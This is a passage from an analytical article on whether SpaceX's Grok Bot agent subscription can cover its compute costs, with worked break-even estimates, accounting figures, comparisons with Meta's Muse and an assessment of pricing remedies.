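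At current rents, a customer who doesn't cover the extra or full cost of work on SpaceX's chips also doesn't cover the rent SpaceX could have charged for them. Grok Bot therefore very likely earned less than a tenant would have paid. The more natural interpretation of Musk's answer to a customer's complaint is that SpaceX was spending too much on heavy users, and that demand from tenants made this harder to justify. He may not have been thinking of tenants when he answered.

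### What the third-quarter accounts show

SpaceX's AI division reported third-quarter revenue of $7.56 billion and an operating profit (profit before interest and tax) of $431 million. In August, SpaceX told analysts that the division had an operating loss of $1.3 billion in the second quarter.

Leases account for much of the change. SpaceX doesn't report revenue separately for each product, but 虎嗅网 combines the published figures with its own estimates:

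| Source of revenue | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Computing leases (estimate) | $4.5 billion |
| Grok (estimate) | $1.9 billion |
| Cursor, from 14 August | $608 million |
| Advertising on X | $540 million |

*SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) attributes more than half of SpaceX's revenue to leases, but that share is the whole AI division's. 虎嗅网 estimates that leases brought in about 31% of SpaceX's total revenue of $14.6 billion.

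The division's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what it sells, was 64.6%. If leases earned that margin, they contributed about $2.9 billion, and the division would have lost roughly $2.5 billion without them. They may have contributed more, since SpaceX describes its leasing margins as high.

A profitable division can contain a product that loses money, but investors would see only the division's total. If Grok Bot had brought in $50 million during the quarter and cost $150 million to serve, the division would have made $531 million without it instead of $431 million.

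Grok Bot was probably too small in that quarter to affect the result much. Even with 400,000 paying users throughout its seven weeks on sale, which is a generous assumption, it would have brought in about $19 million at the Premium price or $129 million at the Ultra price, between 1% and 7% of the estimated Grok revenue. On these figures, most of the increase in Grok revenue, which roughly tripled from the second quarter, must have come from elsewhere, though 虎嗅网 cites Grok Bot as one reason for it.

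The gross margin implies direct costs of about $2.7 billion for the division, which sets a loose upper limit on the cost of serving Grok Bot. That figure should include the cost of serving both paying customers and tenants, though free trials might be counted as marketing instead. Grok Bot could have lost hundreds of millions of dollars without its costs coming near that limit.

The quarter also ended a month before Musk's remark, and Grok Bot probably kept growing in October, so most of the cost he was complaining about may appear in the fourth-quarter accounts. It will be hard to identify even there, because SpaceX has already told investors to expect the whole company's gross margin to fall from 62.4% to about 55% for other reasons. The third quarter included one-time gains and an unusually profitable mix of customers.

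### Why capital spending is a different cost

SpaceX spent $16.4 billion on AI infrastructure in the third quarter, more than twice the division's revenue. Osmonbekov mentions this spending when discussing Grok Bot's "cost dilemma", but the total is a poor measure of what it costs to serve the product.

Capital spending is money for equipment that a company will use for years. When SpaceX buys a GPU, it pays the full price at once but enters the cost in its accounts gradually, as depreciation. If all $16.4 billion went into equipment with a five-year life, depreciation would be about $820 million per quarter once the equipment was in use. The division could therefore report a profit in a quarter when it spent far more than it took in.

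Most of the equipment also has other users. Tenants rent much of it, and SpaceX uses some to train models. Lange quotes Musk as expecting training to need "maybe 10%" of the company's capacity. Dividing $16.4 billion by 800,000 users gives $20,500 each, which is not a useful figure because it includes the cost of the chips that run Claude and Gemini.

SpaceX spent about $10 billion more in the quarter than its operations brought in, and it ended the quarter with just under $90 billion in cash and securities. 虎嗅网 reports that SpaceX expects to start raising money in the first half of 2027. This gives the company a strong reason to prefer tenants who pay billions every month, which makes lost rent more pressing even though it isn't an expense.

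### What SpaceX would have to disclose

To show which cost was too high, SpaceX would first have to report Grok Bot's revenue and explain how it divides revenue from bundled subscriptions among products. Crediting Grok Bot with only $10 of a $30 Premium plan, instead of the full amount, could turn a profit into a loss.

SpaceX would then have to publish Grok Bot's direct costs: electricity, cloud computing and payments to other AI companies. If these costs exceeded revenue, they alone would explain Musk's remark. The split between SpaceX's own models and outside ones would be especially useful, because the company can reduce its payments to Anthropic by choosing Grok more often.

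To calculate the full cost, investors would need to know how many GPUs SpaceX sets aside for Grok Bot and how it allocates their cost. SpaceX could reasonably base Grok Bot's share on either the number of GPUs reserved or the average number in use. If it reserves 10,000 GPUs for busy hours but uses 4,000 on average, the monthly share at the $1,117 per GPU calculated above is $11.2 million by the number reserved and $4.5 million by the number in use.

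Estimating the opportunity cost requires knowing what tenants offered for the same GPUs in October and whether SpaceX turned any of them away for lack of capacity, which Grok Bot's accounts would not show. If Grok Bot took in $30 million that month, had direct bills of $15 million and used $10 million worth of chips and buildings, it covered its full cost, and only lost rent could have made it too expensive. If its direct bills were instead $40 million, it lost money whether or not anyone wanted to rent the chips.

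## Whether falling costs can outrun rising use

A subscriber who costs SpaceX more than the monthly fee today could be profitable next year if Grok Bot becomes cheap enough to run. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has openly made this case for Muse, his company's agent. For Grok Bot, the case for patience has three premises:

1. The cost of a task is falling fast.
2. Users will stay while it falls.
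3. Businesses will pay for finished work.

If all of them are true, SpaceX's early losses bring in customers who later become profitable. If costs fall but those customers leave, SpaceX will have paid for their usage and got little in return.

### How fast AI is getting cheaper

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year, or about 19% a month. The two, who work with the research group Epoch AI, calculated the cheapest way to reach a fixed score at different dates over three years, using five benchmarks in math, science and games of skill such as chess.

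For example, in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for four hundredths of a cent. This 725-fold fall was much steeper than the average of 13-fold a year, which would have cut the price about 47-fold in 18 months.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) reports that the price of a given level of performance has fallen by an average of 47% a quarter since 2023. The decline slows over time, from a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches that level to 4.7-fold a year two years later. The rate also depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of math problems and only 3.23-fold on another.

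These figures are prices, but SpaceX needs its own costs to fall. Nils Lehr, a reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that AI companies sell at a loss, so prices may have fallen partly because subsidies grew. A constant subsidy wouldn't affect the trend, because if companies always charged half their cost, prices and costs would fall at the same rate. Growing subsidies may exaggerate the trend, but they can't account for most of it. Subsidies alone could explain two years of 13-fold annual falls only if companies went from charging their full cost to charging 1/169 of it.

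Another reader, Mira, raised a problem that matters more for Grok Bot. Mira expects the cost of finished work, including retries, checks and the person who approves the result, to fall much more slowly than the cost of answering exam questions. A GPQA question needs one answer, while the cost of running an agent depends heavily on how many steps it takes and how often it fails.

The estimate also holds quality fixed, whereas SpaceXSI keeps replacing its models with better ones. It has kept the same input and output prices from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.7, so customers have received better models instead of cheaper tokens. The company could still save by using fewer tokens. Its own AWS product listing, *Grok 4.5*, puts the model's number of steps per task at less than half that of comparable leading models. Halving the 40 steps of the invoice task would cut its price from $1.18 to $0.40 with perfect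 caching. But a comparison with rivals is weak evidence of how fast Grok's own cost per task is falling. Musk has also promised automatic token optimization for Grok Bot, without giving a figure, according to Basenor's *Grok Bot Is Getting Cheaper*.

Better hardware accounts for some of the decline. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarizes a November 2026 estimate that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so chips are getting better at running agents as well as more numerous. If demand for agents grows even faster, capacity will stay scarce, and SpaceX will continue to give up the high rents it could charge for the chips it uses for Grok Bot.

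### The break-even condition

Whether a subscriber pays for the service depends on this ratio:

Cost ÷ revenue = (cost per task × tasks per user) ÷ revenue per user

A flat fee keeps revenue per user the same, so the ratio of compute cost to revenue falls only if the cost per task falls faster than the number of tasks per user rises.

Suppose, for illustration, that cost starts at three times revenue; SpaceX has not published the real ratio. If the cost per task falls 19% a month and use per user grows 10%, the ratio of cost to revenue changes by a factor of 0.81 × 1.10 = 0.89 each month, and SpaceX breaks even after about nine months. If use grows 30% a month, the factor is 1.05, so the ratio rises and SpaceX never breaks even.

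The table shows the number of months to break even at different rates.

| Yearly fall in cost per task | Use per user stays the same | Use grows 10% a month | Use grows 20% a month | Use grows 30% a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (Epoch AI's average) | 5 | 9 | 35 | Never |
| 10-fold (Meta's aim for Muse) | 6 | 11 | 115 | Never |
| 4.7-fold (Epoch AI's rate for a two-year-old score) | 9 | 33 | Never | Never |

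Growth of 30% a month is hard to sustain. After a year, someone who started by giving a Bot 15 tasks a week would be giving it about 350 a week. At 10% a month, the same person would reach 47, which is easier to imagine for a product that runs unattended. Musk gave no rate when he said that weekly use per customer was rising, so we can't tell which column is closest to the actual rate.

The weekly allowance limits this growth, but SpaceX may not keep the savings. If each task needs fewer tokens, customers can run more tasks on the same allowance, and those who always use all of it will cost as much as before. SpaceX saves money on these customers only if it can process each token more cheaply or if it reduces the allowance.

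Adding subscribers doesn't by itself worsen the ratio of cost to revenue. If each subscriber pays $30 a month and costs $90, the ratio is three whether there are 800,000 subscribers or 1.6 million. The monthly loss doubles from $48 million to $96 million, which affects SpaceX's cash but not whether the product can eventually cover its costs. The ratio does change if the new users differ from the old ones. It rises when someone who already pays for X tries Grok Bot for the first time, because that adds cost but no revenue, and it falls when a new customer pays but rarely uses it.

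### Longer tasks and more expensive models

The calculation so far assumes that a task stays the same size. But people tend to give agents bigger jobs as the agents improve, and SpaceXSI encourages this. The company's *Building an accounting team with Grok Bot* (Bains, Smerdon and Jenks, 2026) describes five Bots that each handle a whole accounting job. One checks contracts and opens or closes customer accounts, and another verifies contract details and generates invoices. The Bots involve a person only when the work needs judgment or approval.

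An agent rereads its history at every step, so a task's cost grows faster than its length. Doubling the invoice task from 40 steps to 80 raises its cost from $1.18 to $3.96. If the typical task doubled in length every year, with the same effect on cost, a 13-fold yearly fall would shrink to about 3.9-fold. With 10% monthly growth in the number of tasks, break-even would then take more than five years instead of nine months.

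Some of the new work won't come from user requests. *Giving every team a data scientist with Grok Bot* (Xu, 2026) describes a shared Bot that is available around the clock and contributes to Slack discussions without being asked. Once an employee adds it to a channel, it can create work every day.

Harder jobs may also need more expensive models. SpaceXSI chooses the model, but a mistake in a contract is more serious than a badly sorted email, and rivals will offer their best models for such work. Moving the invoice task from Grok to Claude raises its list price from $1.18 to $1.79, which would cancel about two months of price declines at Epoch AI's average rate.

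### Meta's plan for Muse

Meta faces the same problem on a larger scale. Zuckerberg told analysts in October that Muse was costly to run and that the company expected to improve its compute efficiency tenfold within a year, Osmonbekov reports. That improvement would cut the cost of the same amount of use by about 17% a month, so use per user could grow by up to 21% a month without raising Meta's cost per user. The tenfold improvement is only a target, however, and Meta has not explained how it measures efficiency.

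One way to lower costs is to train smaller models that imitate larger ones. According to a translation of Meta's earnings call in 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), Zuckerberg said the company would soon release a lighter model with the intelligence of Muse Wonder, its most capable model at the time. He thought Muse could become highly profitable within a few years if efficiency kept improving quickly.

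虎嗅网's *扎克伯格谈Muse* (2026) reports that Meta gives each Muse user 100 million tokens a week and a virtual machine for free. At Grok's list price, those tokens would cost $50 even if they all came from the cache, which is seven times what a Premium subscriber pays SpaceX in a week. Most people presumably use far less than the full allowance. About 25% of those who have set up Muse use it on a given day.

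Meta's revenue can grow with use, which is the main difference from a flat subscription. The company plans to take a commission from merchants when Muse helps someone buy something, and to sell subscriptions to businesses and heavy users. More than a quarter of users shop with Muse, and their average order is over $200. At an assumed commission of 3%, a $200 order would bring in $6, so a person who used the whole allowance would have to place more than eight orders a week to cover $50, while someone who used a tenth of it would need fewer than one.

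Bell (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* that Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per user than Meta's existing apps. Those apps bring in hundreds of dollars per user each year in the United States. Until Muse reaches that level, Meta can pay for it from advertising, which brought in $63.1 billion in the third quarter, much as SpaceX can use its income from computing leases. Muse is therefore evidence that another large company is willing to wait for a return, but it hasn't yet shown that waiting is profitable.

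### Will users stay?

Subscribers have to stay long after break-even for SpaceX to recover its early losses on them. If costs per task fall 13-fold a year and use grows 10% a month, SpaceX would lose about $260 over the first ten months on the subscriber who pays $30 a month and costs $90 at first. Later profits would not make up for that loss until more than two years after the subscription began.

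Falling prices make it harder to keep customers that long. Martindale (2026) argues in *The price of AI is crashing* that vendor loyalty and subscriptions have limited appeal when prices can drop so fast. If a rival can offer the same work for much less next year, SpaceX will have to cut its price or give customers more for the same price. In the example, if competition reduced the fee by 5% a month, break-even would take about 16 months instead of nine. The fast decline in costs therefore makes the first premise plausible but weakens the second.

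Grok Bot does have ways to keep customers. A shared Bot stores a team's files, instructions, app connections and memories, according to SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026). A company that switched to another agent would have to rebuild all this. An individual who uses a Bot to compare flights would lose much less by switching.

The average cost per subscriber also depends on who stays. Suppose that eight of ten subscribers cost $5 a month each and two cost $100, for an average of $24 against a $30 fee. If four of the light users cancel because they hardly need the product, the average cost for the remaining six rises to about $37, and SpaceX loses money even though no one's usage has changed. Heavy users have the most reason to keep a subsidized subscription, so a high retention rate could be bad for SpaceX if it came mostly from them.

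### What SpaceXSI's support desk can show

The best published evidence that businesses might pay for finished work comes from SpaceXSI itself. In September the company described using Grok Bot to answer customers of its own products. Support tickets had risen 175%, and SpaceXSI said it hadn't hired anyone to handle them, though it might otherwise have added 200 people. It put the cost of resolving a ticket at "as low as $0.20 to $0.30", compared with the $1 to $4 that traditional AI support tools charge.

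At Grok's list prices and under the invoice example's assumptions, 20 to 30 cents pays for about 12 to 16 steps with perfect caching. That seems enough to read a customer's message, look up the account and write an answer, so the figure is believable for a simple ticket. But "as low as" means the low end of the range, not the average. eesel's *Grok 4.5 pricing* notes that a twelve-turn conversation costs more than a three-turn one. eesel sells a competing support tool, but this follows from how agents work.

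SpaceXSI is also comparing a vendor's price of $1 to $4 per resolution with a usage cost of 20 to 30 cents, which apparently leaves out staff time. At first, SpaceXSI let the Bot write only internal notes and required a person to approve every change it made. If an employee who costs $40 an hour spends one minute checking a ticket, the check costs 67 cents, more than the Bot's usage. If the Bot resolves only 60% of the tickets it attempts at 25 cents each, the usage cost per resolved ticket is 42 cents, and employees still have to handle the rest.

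Approving tickets in batches makes checking much cheaper. In *Using Grok Bot to detect and respond to incidents*, Bowie and Hopkinson (2026) describe a Bot that cleared 204 related tickets in about ten minutes while a support engineer reviewed and approved the batch. At an assumed $60 an hour, the engineer's time would cost about five cents per ticket. However, the tickets all came from customers reporting the same incident, and tickets about 204 different problems would need much more attention.

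SpaceXSI's account of its own product can show that a job is possible, and it is detailed enough to make the company's claims plausible. But it is weak evidence of what other businesses will achieve or pay, because SpaceXSI's support staff work alongside the people who build Grok Bot and the company benefits from publishing its successes. *Your next sales teammate should be a Grok Bot* (Wang, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) also describes in-house use, as do the accounting and data science articles. It would be much more useful to have an outside customer's records, including the share of tickets that customers reopened and the hours employees spent on checks.

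Independent tests of more demanding work are less encouraging. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including the strongest from Anthropic and OpenAI, real tasks from its staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. Epoch AI's research is probably harder than answering support tickets, but the result suggests businesses will still have to pay people to check or finish much of what agents produce.

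Even if the work is valuable, SpaceX may not earn much from it. SpaceXSI tells customers that their plan already includes the usage. At 25 cents each, 28 tickets would use up the $6.92 that a Premium subscriber brings in each week, and a busy support desk can receive that many in an hour. A business that saves thousands of dollars with a $30 plan would gladly renew, but we can't tell from its renewal whether it would pay a fee that covers the cost.

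### The critics' case

According to the technology writer David Gerard, Grok Bot grew quickly because SpaceX subsidized its use, and the company is now squeezing the users it attracted. Ghedin (2026) republished Gerard's article in Portuguese as *Elon Musk admite que o Grok Bot custa caro demais para operar*. Gerard writes that AI companies set low prices to attract users and hoped that running the models would become cheap enough to make a profit, but the companies then began using hundreds or thousands of times more tokens per request for slightly better results. He adds that customers' bills keep rising, even though defenders of the industry say tokens are much cheaper now.

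송 reports that Replit's Amjad Masad warned of a rug pull, which is consistent with this account. Masad sells a rival agent, but he may still be right about subsidies.

This argument is strongest on demand. People who sign up at $30 have shown that they will pay $30 for $90 worth of computation, but many might refuse to pay $90. The doubling of Grok Bot's users between September and October is therefore weak evidence of how many customers SpaceX would have at a price that covered its costs. Business demand may be inflated too. Gerard attributes part of Anthropic's strong second quarter to "tokenmaxxing", in which employees competed to use as much AI as possible so that their executives would look committed to it. Such customers pay for activity rather than finished work, and they may stop when they review their spending.

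Models have become far more capable, though, and the same level of performance now costs a small fraction of what it did, so Gerard is wrong that the technology stopped improving almost immediately. Using more tokens also does more than slightly improve answers. The agents that Bai and colleagues tested used far more tokens than a conversation about code does, but they were trying to fix real software problems.

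Bills can also rise while costs fall, because customers may be buying more work. A company that pays twice as much for four times as many finished tasks is paying half as much per task. Whether the provider benefits depends on how it charges. Extra use brings Anthropic more revenue when it bills a developer by the token, but a flat Grok Bot plan brings in no extra revenue however much the customer uses it. Gerard's objection is therefore much more convincing against flat fees with large allowances than against agents in general.

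### Comparing the remedies

SpaceX has remedies other than waiting for costs to fall. The table shows several of them applied to a subscriber who pays $30 a month and runs 50 tasks at $1.80 each.

| Remedy | Tasks per month | Revenue | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50 | $30 | $90.00 |
| Lower limit | 16 | $30 | $28.80 |
| Higher price | 50 | $90 | $90.00 |
| Metered billing at $2 a task after the first 16 | 50 | $98 | $90.00 |
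| A model that halves the cost per task | 50 | $30 | $45.00 |
| Connectors that replace ten steps with one | 50 | $30 | $59.40 |
| The cheaper model and connectors | 50 | $30 | $29.70 |

The connector row assumes a 34% saving, as in the invoice task when one connector call replaces ten of the 40 steps.

Lowering the limit immediately caps what each subscriber can cost, which is presumably why SpaceXSI did it. But this subscriber would lose two thirds of the work and might leave.

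A higher flat price preserves the usage allowance, but it drives away the subscribers who cost the least to serve. Someone who costs $5 a month to serve has little reason to pay $90, while someone who costs $150 would still pay less than the service costs to provide. If two thirds of subscribers left when the price tripled, revenue would stay the same, and the remaining customers would probably be the most expensive to serve.

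Metered billing is the only remedy in the table that works however fast use grows, because SpaceX only needs to charge more for each extra task than the task costs. Grok Bot has had some metering from the start. Constellation Research noted at launch that token billing began after the weekly usage ran out. But customers can't predict their bills, especially when a Bot works overnight. Some would stop at the end of their allowance, and for them metering would have the same effect as a lower usage limit.

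Businesses might prefer to pay by result. eesel's *Grok Bot pricing 2026* argues for a charge per resolved ticket, so that the bill rises with the value the customer receives. eesel charges this way itself. The provider then bears the risk of long tasks. At $1 per ticket, SpaceX would gain 80 cents on a ticket that cost 20 cents to resolve and lose $2.96 on an 80-step ticket that cost $3.96. This pricing could work for support or invoices, where both sides can agree on what counts as finished, but it would be much harder for a Bot that takes part in Slack discussions.

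Cheaper models leave the price and the amount of work unchanged, and SpaceXSI can introduce them without asking customers because it chooses the model. But they may do poor work. Suppose the cheaper model costs 90 cents per task but fails half the time, and the original model then has to do the job for $1.80. The average cost is $0.90 + 0.5 × $1.80 = $1.80, so the company saves nothing and the customer waits longer. Using cheaper models saves money when SpaceXSI can tell in advance which tasks are easy.

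Where connectors exist, they are the least painful way to cut compute costs, because they usually save tokens and give a Bot fewer chances to make mistakes. Team Bots can already use plugins for Salesforce, Notion and GitHub, and can store credentials for services without a plugin. But many supplier websites and older office programs offer no such access, so a Bot has to operate them through the screen.
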